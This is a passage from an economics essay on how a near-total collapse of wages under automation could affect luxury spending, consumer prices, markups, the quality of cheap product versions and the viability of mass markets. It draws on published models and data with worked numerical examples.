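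Price rises therefore explain much of the loss of customers, but brands could charge 50% more and sell to fewer people because their wealthiest customers kept buying. This worked for a few years, but operating profits at the brands Bain tracks fell from 21% of sales in 2022 to 15–16% in 2025 because of higher costs and weak sales.

Brands then slowed their price increases and brought back cheaper items. *Luxury consumers seen nudging sector back to growth despite global tensions* (Barry, 2026) reported that customers were returning by June 2026, and BCG found that occasional buyers' willingness to spend had improved more than any other group's. Even so, Bain's estimate of the number of buyers fell by another 15 million in 2026. Luxury companies turned back to middle-income customers when the rich alone could not keep profits growing, but few of those customers would remain if wages collapsed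 almost completely.

### Luxury sales and the stock market

People who live off capital are likely to adjust their spending when the value of that capital changes. Aït-Sahalia, Parker and Yogo (2004) tested this in *Luxury Goods and the Equity Premium*. Because household surveys reach few rich people, they used sellers' figures, including the US sales of seven luxury retailers such as Tiffany, Gucci, Hermès and LVMH. They calculated each year's growth using only retailers with figures for both that year and the year before, so that adding a new company to the data would not inflate growth.

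In their model, a household buys basic goods (C) and luxuries (L). If both have the same price, a household rich enough to buy luxuries divides its spending so that the last dollar brings the same benefit from either:

1 ÷ (C − a)^φ = 1 ÷ (L + b)^ψ

Here *a* is the minimum of basic goods the household needs, and *b* reflects that it can do without luxuries entirely. Because φ is larger than ψ, extra basic goods lose their appeal faster than extra luxuries do. With invented values of a = 10, b = 100, φ = 2 and ψ = 1, a household that spends 330 buys 30 of basic goods and 300 of luxuries. If a stock market crash makes it cut its spending by a fifth, to 264, it buys 28 of basic goods and 236 of luxuries. Grocers lose 6% of the household's business and jewelers lose 21%.

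Sales data also show luxury spending moving with the stock market. Growth in luxury retail sales had a correlation of 0.3 with stock returns in excess of those on safe government debt, about twice the correlation for ordinary consumption. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. US imports from a group of seventy French luxury companies had a correlation of almost 0.6, though over only 15 years. Tiffany's sales fell sharply around the market declines of 1969, 1974, 1990 and 2001, sometimes a year later.

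Aït-Sahalia and colleagues used luxury retail sales to study why stocks pay so much more than safe investments. Ordinary consumption barely moves with the market, so explaining such high returns with it requires investors to have an implausible fear of risk, with a coefficient of risk aversion between 50 and 173. Using luxury sales instead lowers the coefficient to about 7, because the people who own most of the stocks change their spending when the market moves. In the study's data, the richest 1% of households owned 47% of all stock wealth, and the richest 5% owned 75%.

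With a correlation of 0.3, more than 90% of the yearly variation in luxury sales comes from other causes. The correlation was weaker for broader measures, at 0.11 for all jewelry sales and negative for imported jewelry, perhaps because middle-income people buy so much of it. Some of the link may also come from pay, since bankers' bonuses rise and fall with the market.

Recent evidence that luxury sales follow share prices is also mixed. American luxury sales slowed in early 2025, when share prices fell, and recovered with the market later that year, according to D'Arpizio and Levato. In China, share prices rose by 25% in 2025 and the number of billionaires by 30%, yet luxury sales were weak for most of the year. Chinese families hold much more of their wealth in housing than in shares, and house prices were falling. Investors apparently expect luxury sales in the United States to keep following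 share prices. European luxury shares have lost about 22% in 2026, and Reuters attributes part of the recent decline to fears that a fall in technology stocks would reduce American wealth.

BCG describes its top tier of luxury customers as "structurally indifferent to macroeconomic cycles", which is hard to reconcile with Tiffany's record. BCG's figures cover 2015 to 2025, when US share prices more than tripled and every fall was short, so these customers did not face a long decline in share prices during that period.

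If capital income replaced most wages, this link would affect much more of the economy. In the earlier example with output held at 100, exclusive goods grew from 9.6 to 21.4 as workers' income fell to 5. Luxury sales in the study varied by about 10% a year. If stock returns vary by about 17 percentage points, a 20% fall in share prices would go with a drop in luxury sales of about 3.5% based on the correlation for the seven retailers, or 8% based on the one for French imports. Sellers of exclusive goods would then lose 0.7 to 1.7 units of output, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 before wages collapsed.

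The larger of these losses is enough for a mild recession, and the estimate may be too low. It is based on the spending habits of rich people, many of whom also had salaries, and owners with no other income might cut back more. But companies keep dividends much steadier than share prices, so owners who live on dividends could keep spending about as much during a crash.

A stock market crash would hurt supermarkets and other sellers of basic goods less, as long as owners kept their basic purchases steady. People still working for the rich would be the most exposed. If the remaining jobs were mostly in hand-made goods and personal service, cooks, tailors and nannies would lose their wages when share prices fell, even if they owned no shares.

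## How far falling prices make up for lost wages

A worker who loses half her pay can live as well as before if the price of everything she buys also halves. Optimists expect automation to have a similar effect, because the machines that replace workers also make products cheaper. A small income could then buy a lot. Whether workers end up poorer depends on how far prices fall compared with wages, and some prices may not fall at all.

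### A household with a fifth of its old income

Suppose a household spends its whole income of 100, with 60 going to *automated goods*, such as software, clothes and legal advice, and 40 to *scarce goods*, mainly land, energy and materials. Then automated goods become 90% cheaper, scarce goods stay the same price, and the household's income falls by 80%, to 20.

The old basket now costs 6 + 40 = 46, so the household can buy 20 ÷ 46, or about 43% of it. If the price of scarce goods also rises by half, the basket costs 6 + 60 = 66 and the household can buy 30% of it. The table shows the same calculation for other incomes.

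| Income left, out of 100 | Part of the old basket it buys | Part it buys if scarce goods rise by half |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 143% | 100% |
| 50 | 109% | 76% |
| 46 | 100% | 70% |
| 20 | 43% | 30% |
| 5 | 11% | 8% |

A household that loses half its income is still slightly better off as long as scarce goods don't get more expensive. A large fall in wages therefore doesn't have to make workers poorer, but at these prices losing nearly all their wages always does.

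The household with an income of 20 would need a transfer of 26 to restore its old standard of living, or 46 if the price of scarce goods has risen by half. Cheaper automated goods could not restore that standard alone, because even if they were free, the household could afford only half of the scarce goods it used to buy. Without a transfer, the price of scarce goods would also have to fall by 65%.

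This calculation may overstate the loss, because people change what they buy when prices change. Many economic models assume that a household keeps dividing its spending in the same proportions. This household would then spend 12 on automated goods and 8 on scarce ones, and get twice as many automated goods as before and a fifth as many scarce ones. Its standard of living under the usual formula would be 2^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 80% of the old level. But that is plausible only if twice as many clothes and apps can make up for having a fifth as much housing.

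### Which prices fall

Prices can fall furthest where nearly all the cost is human work or computation, as with a translation, a tax return or a contract. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that the price of an abundant digital good may approach zero even when people benefit enormously from it.

Physical goods have costs other than wages. If wages account for 60% of the cost of a shirt, counting everyone from the cotton farm to the shop, and machines do the same work for a tenth of the money, the shirt becomes 54% cheaper. A 90% fall would require the cotton, the energy and the looms to become much cheaper as well. Sellers would also have to pass the savings on to buyers.

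The same limit applies to the whole economy. Pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, so if AI did all the work at no cost and no other cost changed, prices would fall by about half on average. The example is slightly more generous, since the household's basket became 54% cheaper. Prices can fall further only if output grows enough to reduce the profit, interest and rent included in the price of each item.

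The total buying power of wages, measured in an average mix of goods, equals the labor share times real output. If the labor share fell from 60% to 5%, real output would have to grow twelvefold for workers to afford as much as before.

Ruan lists things that may stay scarce even if AI can do most cognitive work, including energy, land, minerals, computing equipment, care and positional goods. Owners' spending can push up the prices of some of these. Owners may want bigger houses on more land, and their companies need sites, electricity and copper for data centers and factories. Energy may become cheaper again once robots have built more power stations, but the amount of land in a city center is fixed.

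Human work also becomes cheaper when wages collapse, so an owner of capital can hire a barber for much less than before. The barber gains nothing when she hires another worker, because an hour of her work still buys about an hour of someone else's. People without jobs in the automated economy could therefore keep cutting each other's hair and teaching each other's children, provided they could afford the premises.

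### What happened when light became cheap

The economist William Nordhaus wanted to know how much work people had needed to do for their light. In the mid-1990s, he burned 9 kg of wood in an open fire and sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured the light from each with a meter, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a half, took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992, according to Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now*.

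These figures reflect rising wages as well as cheaper light, but even a huge fall in wages hardly affects people's ability to buy goods that have become this cheap. If the 1992 worker had lost 80% of her wage, she would still have needed only about two seconds of work to buy the same light.

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed how much light people in the United Kingdom used as it became cheaper. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures for price, use and income, with money amounts in 2000 prices.

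| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

During the nineteenth century, people spent more on light as it got cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that a 10% fall in price led people to use 17% more light in the 1860s, but only about 6% more by 2000. By then, a 10% rise in income increased use by only 3%. The early estimates are based on incomplete records, but the table shows the same change.

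Satiation therefore came late and was only partial. Light use in Britain did grow 40,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, which Imas rules out. The price fell only about 3,000-fold, but growth in population and income also raised use. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that better light let people work, study and meet friends after dark, which gave them new reasons to want it. This supports the optimists, because a comparison based on the old basket of goods leaves out the new uses people find for a good once it is cheap.

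But once a good is this cheap, further price cuts save people almost nothing. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* puts the price of light at £2.15 in 2023. A household that spends 0.2% of its income on light would save only that 0.2% if light became free. For the household in the example, scarce goods rise from 40% of the cost of its basket to 87% once automated goods are cheap. So if automated goods then became another 90% cheaper, the household could buy 49% of its old basket instead of 43%.

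### Wages when computers can do all valuable work

The most encouraging theoretical result for workers comes from *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. The paper models an economy in which computers can do any valuable task if they have enough computing power. Human work is then worth the computing power it saves. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce $3 of output, the nurse can earn up to $30 an hour. She earns less if her work isn't worth automating, because computers would take it over as soon as it cost more than $30.

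In the simplest version, where computers have taken over some of every kind of work, output is:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power. Suppose replacing all workers would take 1,000 units and data centers already have another 1,000. Workers then receive half of all income. If the data centers grow to 99,000 units, output rises fiftyfold and workers' share drops to 1%, but their pay buys as much as before. In this model, labor's share of income can approach zero without wages buying any less.

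Restrepo also shows that total wages would never fall below their level before AI. If a small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce more there with the old methods than they earned in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so the workers must earn at least as much in the AI economy as they could produce in the zone.

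This guarantee applies to workers as a group. A surgeon who is paid well for a rare skill would take a pay cut when AI became able to do the last part of her job. If software improves in sudden jumps, total wages can also drop for a while, though not below the starting level.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if workers who leave the AI economy need scarce resources besides their own skills, because they would have to compete with that economy for those resources. For example, a village that farmed without AI would still need fields, and a landowner who could earn more from a data center would not rent them out at the old price.

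### When land is the bottleneck

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) models an economy where machines can replace people perfectly but production also needs another input. It first considers the case where that input is capital, such as buildings and conventional equipment. Each additional machine worker adds its own output but lowers the wage for everyone doing the same work, and owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. If the owners build enough additional capital, wages can return to their old level, even as labor's share of income approaches zero.

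Land changes this result because nobody can add more of it. Machines compete with people for the use of a fixed area, so real wages fall for good and landowners collect the gains. The following formula illustrates this, with invented numbers:

output = land^0.2 × labor^0.8

At the start, output is 100, of which workers earn 80 and landowners 20. Machines then increase the total supply of labor tenfold. Output rises to 631, of which machine owners receive 455, landowners 126 and human workers 50. An hour's pay buys 37% fewer goods than before and rents only a tenth as much land. Workers in this economy become poorer even though output grows sixfold, because wages fall and rents rise.

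Workers could lose even if their pay bought as many manufactured goods as before. Korinek and Stiglitz expect rich owners to take the homes near city centers, so that workers have to live farther out and commute longer. An index of shop prices would not capture that loss. Korinek (2021), in slides on AI and the economy, lists both land and energy as long-run bottlenecks and warns that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

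Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and land income combined would still rise, and society as a whole owns its land just as it owns its labor. That combined rise would help workers who own land but not those who rent their homes.

Korinek and Stiglitz also see ways to limit the damage. If land holds back growth, companies have more reason to invent ways to use less of it, such as taller buildings or higher-yield crops. Governments could also tax land to compensate workers out of landowners' gains, since the tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land available.

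The two models mostly agree about how wages work, but they assume different things about how much production and daily life will depend on things machines cannot make more of, such as land. Since most people need a home near other people, Restrepo's guarantee is probably too optimistic for workers who don't own land. Both models describe an economy where machines can replace people in nearly all work, so neither implies that the smaller falls in labor's share of income seen so far must reduce real wages.

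### Services that advertisers pay for

Some services are free, and a family that lost most of its income could keep using them as long as advertisers kept paying. Advertisers pay to reach people who might buy something. If a thousand people see an advertisement for shoes, two buy a pair, and the seller makes $20 on each, the seller would pay at most $40 to show it. If people's incomes fall and the seller makes only a fifth as many sales, it would pay at most $8.

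Advertisers spend much more per Facebook user in rich regions than in poor ones. Meta (2024), Facebook's parent company, reported total revenue of $40.1 billion for the last quarter of 2023. In that quarter, Facebook brought in about $68 per monthly user in the United States and Canada, $23 in Europe, $5.50 in the Asia-Pacific region and $4.50 in the rest of the world, mainly Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Revenue per user was about 15 times as high in the United States and Canada as in that last group. Income is probably the main reason, but people in poorer countries also buy less online, and their advertising markets are less developed.

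The regional comparison ends there because Meta then stopped publishing Facebook's user numbers, as MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 4Q'23 Update* noted. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025 and 3.58 billion daily users across all its apps that December, or about $56 per daily user for the year. Meta's annual report still divides revenue by region, but it does so by the advertiser's address. Revenue from a Chinese shop that advertises to Americans counts as Asia-Pacific, so these figures cannot show how much revenue users in each region generate.

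Meta keeps serving poorer regions because adding one more person to an existing network costs little. If American households lost 80% of their income and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Facebook's quarterly revenue per user there would fall from $68 to about $14, still three times what it earned in the poorest regions. Social networks, search engines and video sites would probably remain free. After a 95% fall, revenue per user would be $3.40, less than in any region in 2023.

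AI services are harder to give away because every answer uses computing power. If an answer costs half a cent and someone asks 20 questions a day, serving that person costs about $9 a quarter. Advertising worth $14 a quarter would cover this, but $4.50 would not. Unless computing became cheaper, people with little to spend would get a limited version or none, and a free AI tutor that a child used for hours every day would be even harder to fund.

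Companies may have other reasons to serve people who cannot buy much. A messaging app is more useful to rich customers if their poorer relatives use it too, and political campaigns pay to reach voters whatever their income.

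## Prices and quality offered to poorer buyers

A shirt factory that replaces its workers with machines cuts its costs, but shirt prices may not fall. If few customers would leave over the price, the seller can keep the savings as profit. Whether they would leave depends partly on their incomes and on how many rival sellers they can turn to. A seller with both rich and poor customers can also sometimes earn more by deliberately making its cheapest version worse.

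### How buyers' incomes affect markups

The *elasticity* of demand is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. The most profitable markup follows from it:

markup = elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1)

If a coffee shop would lose 5% of its sales by raising its price 1%, its most profitable price is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, times the cost of making one more cup. If it would lose only 3%, that price rises to 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, times the cost.

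The British economist Roy Harrod conjectured in 1936 that people become less sensitive to prices as they get richer. In *Pricing Inequality*, Mongey and Waugh (2025) argue that this happens because an extra dollar is worth more to households with little savings, so a small price difference makes them switch to a cheaper brand. Sangani (2022), in *Markups Across the Income Distribution*, emphasizes time instead. Well-paid people give up more income for each hour they spend looking for lower prices.

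Sangani tested the conjecture on about 26 million purchases that US households made in 2007, comparing the price paid with the item's wholesale cost. Shops charged 32% more than the wholesale cost on average. The markup was 45% on butter and 33% on margarine, and richer households buy more butter relative to margarine. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rich people pay higher mark-ups*, a product's retail markup is 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points higher when the share of its customers who earn over $100,000 is ten points higher. High-income households pay markups nine points higher than low-income ones, and half of that gap arises within the same store.

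Using a model of bargain-hunting, Sangani then estimated that changes in US incomes since 1950 had raised retail markups by nine points, with a third of that due to the growing spread of incomes. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because Sangani's July 2022 slides give 4 to 8 points instead of 2.5 to 5.2, and 14 points instead of nine.

A product might also have rich customers because it is expensive, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that income drives markups. Studies of sudden income changes help test whether it does. Pytka (2024) used the 2008 US stimulus payments and found that higher prices absorbed 8% to 22% of the extra spending that followed a temporary rise in income. Gupta (2024) found that Indian manufacturers selling to poor households raised their markups when those households' incomes rose, while manufacturers selling to the rich did not.

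In Mongey and Waugh's model, a one-time payment to households worth 1% of GDP raises the average markup by 0.3 percentage points. If this effect also works in reverse, sellers would lower their markups on workers' purchases when wages fell, but the relief would be small. At the same rate, a loss of household income worth 10% of GDP would lower the average markup by about three percentage points.

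### When rich and poor pay the same price

Even that relief depends on who else is shopping, because most shops charge everyone the same price. Mongey and Waugh show that the price elasticity of demand a seller faces is then the average of its customers' elasticities, weighted by how much each customer buys.

Suppose a bottle of shampoo costs $2 to supply, workers have an elasticity of 5 and owners have an elasticity of 3. A shop that sold only to workers would charge $2.50, and one that sold only to owners would charge $3. If workers' share of purchases drops from 74% to 9%, as in the earlier example with output held at 100, the price rises from $2.57 to $2.92. Workers have lost most of their income and now pay 13% more, because the shop loses few sales if they leave. Even if poverty doubled their elasticity to 10, the price would still rise to $2.76.

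Sangani estimates in his slides that richer shoppers already raise the markups that low-income households pay by nine points. In *Inequality and Market Power*, Hu, Macedoni and Xu (2025) compared the prices of identical grocery products across US counties from 2004 to 2018. They report that where inequality was one standard deviation higher, widely bought staples cost 1% to 2% more and products with small market shares cost less. Most of the stores had customers from every income group, so the result is hard to explain by rich and poor people shopping in different places.

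Poor buyers do better when they buy different brands than rich buyers, which they often do. This has a large effect on prices. Mongey and Waugh attribute 58% of the difference in markups between large and small firms to which households buy from them, and the rest to the market power that comes with size.

### Why a seller spoils its cheap version

A company that serves both richer and poorer buyers can try to charge them different prices by selling two versions of its product. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out which versions a monopolist would offer if it knew how many buyers there were of each type but couldn't tell which type a given buyer was.

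Take a railway that sells seats of different quality, q. A passenger values a seat at θq, where θ is the amount the passenger will pay for one more unit of quality. It is θ_l for poorer passengers, who make up a share μ of the total, and θ_h for richer ones. Supplying a seat costs q²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. The ideal seat for each passenger has quality θ, the point where a further improvement would cost more than it is worth to that passenger. The railway's own choice takes four steps, which Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, sets out:

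1. Poorer passengers have no cheaper seat to turn to, so the railway charges them the full value of theirs, θ_l × q_l.
2. A richer passenger who bought that seat would enjoy θ_h × q_l and pay only θ_l × q_l, a gain of (θ_h − θ_l) × q_l. To sell the better seat, the railway must price it low enough to leave the passenger the same gain.
3. Improving the cheap seat by one unit therefore earns θ_l − q_l more from each poorer passenger, after costs, and loses θ_h − θ_l on each richer one.
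4. Profit is highest where the total gain equals the total loss, μ(θ_l − q_l) = (1 − μ)(θ_h − θ_l).

Rearranging gives the quality of the cheap seat:

q_l = θ_l − ((1 − μ) ÷ μ) × (θ_h − θ_l)

The better seat has its ideal quality, θ_h, but the cheap seat is worse than its ideal, and the shortfall grows with the gap between the two groups.

Suppose nine passengers in ten are poorer, so μ is 0.9. Poorer passengers will pay $1 per unit of quality, and richer passengers will pay $1.50. The railway then offers a cheap seat with a quality of 0.94 instead of 1. For every ten passengers, this cut costs the railway 1.4 cents of profit on the nine cheap seats and lets it charge 2.8 cents more for the good one.

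If poorer passengers' willingness to pay for each unit of quality falls to $0.20 and richer passengers' rises to $3, the formula gives a negative number and the railway drops the cheap seat. Each unit of quality in that seat would bring in at most $1.80 from nine poorer passengers but force the railway to cut the price of the good seat by $2.80. The poorer nine-tenths of passengers can no longer travel, although they would pay more than a modest seat costs to supply.

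The formula also implies that the monopolist serves poorer buyers only if θ_l is greater than (1 − μ) × θ_h. If one buyer in ten is rich, poorer buyers must be willing to pay more than a tenth of what the rich will pay for quality.

The buyers in Mussa and Rosen's model differ in taste, but the two economists expected differences in income to lead to similar conclusions. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, the formula shows how the cheap version changes as the poorest 90% of buyers receive a smaller share of total income.

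| Share of income going to the poorest 90% | Quality of the cheap version, compared with the ideal for these buyers |
|---|---|
| 70% | 68% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 47% or less | No cheap version |

Under these assumptions, a monopolist stops selling to poorer buyers long before their income reaches zero. But the table describes most markets today poorly. The poorest 90% of Americans receive roughly 63% to 70% of income after taxes and transfers. At that share, the table would imply that monopolists offer them goods about half to two-thirds as good as they should be. Willingness to pay also falls less than income for necessities such as medicine, and most sellers have rivals.

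Some sellers with few rivals have deliberately made their cheap versions worse. Bornstein and Peter (2026), in *IneQuality*, describe the early British railways, where each company had its route to itself and third-class passengers rode in open wagons. The French engineer Dupuit saw the same practice in France. He wrote in 1849 that a roof would have cost little and that companies left it off "to frighten the rich" away from third class. In 1844 Parliament required every company to run at least one covered third-class train a day for no more than a penny a mile. The companies obeyed, but scheduled these trains at the least convenient hours.

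In 1991 Intel, which had more than 70% of the market for PC processors, introduced a cheaper version of its 486 chip. It was physically the same as the expensive one, but Intel had disabled the part that speeds up mathematical calculations.

With software, the practice costs almost nothing. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, point out that once a company has written its best version, it could give that version to everyone at no extra cost. If buyers value quality as the train passengers do, a monopolist sells poorer buyers either the full version or nothing, and the dividing line is again (1 − μ) × θ_h. But many programs have basic functions that nearly everyone values, such as typing a letter, and advanced ones that only some buyers will pay much for. For such programs, the monopolist sells poorer buyers a stripped-down version instead of excluding them.

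### How competition protects the cheap version

A rival railway on the same route could have won third-class passengers by putting roofs on their carriages. Bornstein and Peter include this kind of competition in a model of the whole economy. In each industry, firms with stronger and weaker brands sell one version of their product to households with above-median incomes and another to those below.

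A firm with a weak brand charges low markups, so a rich customer who switches to its cheap version saves little more than the difference in production costs. Few want to switch, so the firm has no reason to make the cheap version worse. A firm with a strong brand charges a high markup on both versions, which widens the dollar gap between their prices and tempts rich customers to buy the cheap one. To keep them from switching, the firm lowers the cheap version's quality, raises its price, and cuts the price of the better version.

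In a model matched to the United States in 2022, market power leaves low-income households 4.8% worse off than they would be if every product had the ideal quality and went to the ideal buyers. High-income households are 2.0% better off, because they pay less for the better versions of products and because labor that would have gone into making decent cheap goods goes into improving expensive ones. The cheap versions are about 3% worse than ideal at firms with weak brands and up to 8% worse at firms with the strongest brands. Rising market concentration since 1980 has widened the gap in living standards between the two groups by 0.9 percentage points.

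Evidence for the mechanism comes from grocery purchases between 2007 and 2020. If dominant brands neglect poorer buyers, they should sell relatively more to richer ones, especially where they face little competition. Across 869 product categories, the top firm's market share was typically about 4% larger among households with above-median incomes than among other households. In categories where concentration was one standard deviation higher, the difference was about 10%.

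This result fits the model but doesn't show that any firm made a product worse. Richer households may like famous brands, which may dominate the more concentrated categories. The welfare figures depend on the model's assumptions about how easily shoppers switch between brands.

Bornstein and Peter's households are also much closer in income than workers and owners would be after a collapse in wages. The richer half spends only 1.9 times as much as the poorer half. Their equations imply that a firm has a reason to spoil its cheap version only if its markup would otherwise exceed

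ln(r) ÷ (1 − 1/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm and r is the ratio of rich to poor households' spending. At today's ratio of 1.9, the limit is about 1.35, and every firm in their US calibration exceeds it. If the rich spent ten times as much as the poor, the limit would be 2.56, and most firms would stop spoiling their cheap versions.

A wider income gap makes poor buyers worse off in Mussa and Rosen's model, but in Bornstein and Peter's it can stop sellers from deliberately spoiling the cheap version. The results differ because rich people would consider the cheap version only in Mussa and Rosen's model. Rich passengers in that model value each extra unit of quality equally, so they would take even a very bad seat if it were cheap enough. Bornstein and Peter's rich households find a product with a tenth of the usual quality almost unbearable, so they don't want it despite its low price.

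Mussa and Rosen's version seems closer to the truth for software, films or generic drugs, where the cheap product does much the same job as the expensive one. Bornstein and Peter's suits housing or commuting, where a millionaire won't move to a crowded hostel to save money. Poor buyers would still get bad housing, but the reason would be that they couldn't afford anything better.

In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model of digital markets, competition drives the price of any version that at least two firms can supply down to zero, so poorer buyers get it free. But the leading firm then earns less from its best version and invests less in its quality.

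### When people trade down to cheap goods

Competition helps poor buyers less if few companies make cheap goods. In *Do Poor Households Pay Higher Markups in Recessions?*, Becker (2024) found that poor households in US grocery data buy almost only the cheapest brands, while rich households mostly buy premium ones. Middle-income households buy both and switch between them when prices change, which limits how much sellers of either kind can charge.

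In a recession, many of these households switch to budget brands. They then no longer consider premium brands an alternative, and they have nothing cheaper to switch to. Makers of budget goods gain customers who are less likely to leave, so they can raise their markups. Becker estimated this effect by putting the actual changes in household spending into a model that held production costs and the number of firms fixed.

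| Recession | Change in budget markups (points) | Change in premium markups (points) | Change in budget prices relative to premium prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | +5.68 | +2.30 | +2.6% |
| COVID-19 | +4.27 | −2.71 | +5.3% |

In the Great Recession, this raised the price of the poorest fifth's usual purchases by 4.3% and that of the richest fifth's by 1.8%. Actual prices, which also reflect changes in costs, moved in the same direction, as cheap goods became more expensive relative to premium ones during and after both recessions. Becker also separated the effects of the fall in average spending and the change in inequality. Lower spending mainly raised markups on budget goods, while higher inequality raised markups on both budget and premium goods because fewer households in the middle could switch between them.

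Other models predict the opposite. In Nord's model, as Becker describes it, people who lose income look harder for bargains, and shops respond by cutting markups on cheap and expensive goods alike. Nord studies shops and leaves out competition among manufacturers, while Becker studies manufacturers and assumes that shops add no markup. Shops could therefore cut their margin on a can of soup while its manufacturer raises the wholesale price.

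If wages fell sharply, poor buyers would probably benefit from being price-sensitive where several companies made cheap goods and customers could easily compare them. The rise in the relative price of cheap goods that Becker describes would be larger where one or two companies dominated the budget end of the market. In his model of the Great Recession, that price rises by about one point more in markets where the budget end was one standard deviation more concentrated.

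His effect should also be strongest while middle-income households are still trading down. After a lasting collapse in wages, most of them would already have traded down, and other companies would have had time to enter the budget market and push prices down.

### Personalized pricing

Companies deliberately make cheap versions worse because they can't tell which buyers would pay more. A railway that knew each passenger's willingness to pay could offer everyone a suitable seat at a different price, and would have no reason to leave the roofs off its cheap wagons. Mussa and Rosen show that a monopolist with this knowledge sells each buyer the quality they would get in a competitive market, but charges the most that buyer would pay for it.

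In the example where poorer passengers will pay $0.20 per unit of quality and richer ones $3, personalized pricing brings back the poorer nine-tenths of passengers. They pay 4 cents for a seat of quality 0.2, which costs the railway 2 cents to supply. In the milder example, where the two groups will pay $1 and $1.50 per unit, everyone was already traveling. The quality of poorer passengers' seats rises from 0.94 to 1, and the price for richer passengers rises from $1.78 to $2.25. In both examples, poorer passengers pay exactly what the seat is worth to them, so traveling leaves them no better off than staying at home.

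Low-income households gain more if sellers also compete. Bornstein and Peter consider an economy where firms can sell to the two income groups separately but still face rivals. Low-income households are then only 0.3% worse off than in the ideal case, instead of 4.8%. High-income households lose their 2.0% advantage and also end up 0.3% worse off. This assumes that every firm can identify a customer's income group. If only the dominant firm had the data to do this, its rivals would put less pressure on its prices.

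Personalized prices aren't necessarily lower for poorer buyers, because sellers charge more to customers who are unlikely to leave, whatever their income. Becker found that households that mostly buy cheap brands respond less to changes in those brands' prices than households that usually buy premium ones. A supermarket app that used past purchases to target discounts at the most price-sensitive shoppers would therefore offer the discount on budget pasta to the richer shopper.

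Buyers can also hide what they would pay. Ray notes that a customer who chooses the expensive option reveals a high willingness to pay, which the seller can use to raise the price. Rich customers who expect this will choose the cheap option. Resale can also undermine discounts for poorer buyers, who could buy a shirt at the lower price and sell it to richer ones. A seller can tie an airline ticket or a software account to one person more easily than it can a shirt.

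A seller who knows exactly how much each buyer will pay can set personalized prices, but still won't sell to someone who can't cover the cost of producing one more unit. For software, that cost is close to zero, so a company could profitably charge people a few cents even after wages had almost disappeared. A shirt takes cotton and energy to make, so personalized pricing won't help a buyer who can't pay for those.

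## When a mass market is large enough to serve

A buyer who can pay for the cotton in a shirt may still find that nobody makes one. A company pays fixed costs such as design, machines and tests only if it expects that

number of buyers × (price − unit cost) ≥ fixed cost

A digital kitchen scale might cost $50 million to design and tool up for, plus $5 per unit to make. If households will pay $15, each sale leaves $10 toward the fixed cost, and 5 million buyers cover it. If they will pay only $7, about half as much, each sale leaves $2 and the company needs 25 million buyers, five times as many.

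AI can offset this by doing much of the designers' and engineers' work. If it cuts the fixed cost to $5 million, 2.5 million buyers are enough even at $7.

| Fixed cost | Unit cost | Price households will pay | Buyers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 | $15 | 5 million |
| $50 million | $5 | $7 | 25 million |
| $5 million | $5 | $7 | 2.5 million |
| $5 million | $5 | $5.10 | 50 million |
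| $5 million | $5 | $3 | No number is enough |
| $5 million | $1 | $3 | 2.5 million |

Poorer households can buy the scale if the cost of developing it falls faster than the amount they can pay, but only while they can pay more than the unit cost. If the price a household will pay falls in proportion to its income, a household that would have paid $15 will pay $7 after losing 53% of its income and $3 after losing 80%. A large fall in wages therefore makes the scale harder to sell at a profit, and a near-total fall ends sales to workers unless the scale also becomes much cheaper to make.

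### Why factories need many buyers

In *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (1988; journal version 1989), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny applied the break-even condition to a whole economy to explain why a country with plenty of income might still have no factories.

People in the model buy food first. Anyone with money left buys one each of a list of manufactured goods, starting with the most urgent, so a richer person buys everything a poorer one does and then some more. There are two ways to make each good. Artisans need no set-up but spend α hours on every unit, while a factory takes C hours to set up and then one hour per unit. Competition among artisans keeps their price at cost, and a factory can charge the same price. It saves α − 1 hours on each sale, so

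buyers needed = C ÷ (α − 1)

If an artisan takes three hours to make a chair, and a factory takes 10,000 hours to set up and then one hour per chair, the factory needs 5,000 buyers to break even. The number of different factory-made goods then depends on the income of the 5,000th richest person, because no factory can break even on a good that this person can't afford. Richer people spend the rest of their money on handmade goods.

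Total profit also depends on who owns the factories. At a ratio of three hours to one, two-thirds of a factory's revenue is profit before fixed costs. The 5,000 richest customers cover the fixed costs, so two-thirds of each sale to the less wealthy owners is profit. If those less wealthy owners hold half the shares, they receive 50 cents of each dollar of profit. When they spend it on factory goods, they create another 33 cents of profit, and repeated rounds of this spending raise total profit by 50%. If they hold only a tenth of the shares, total profit rises by 7%.

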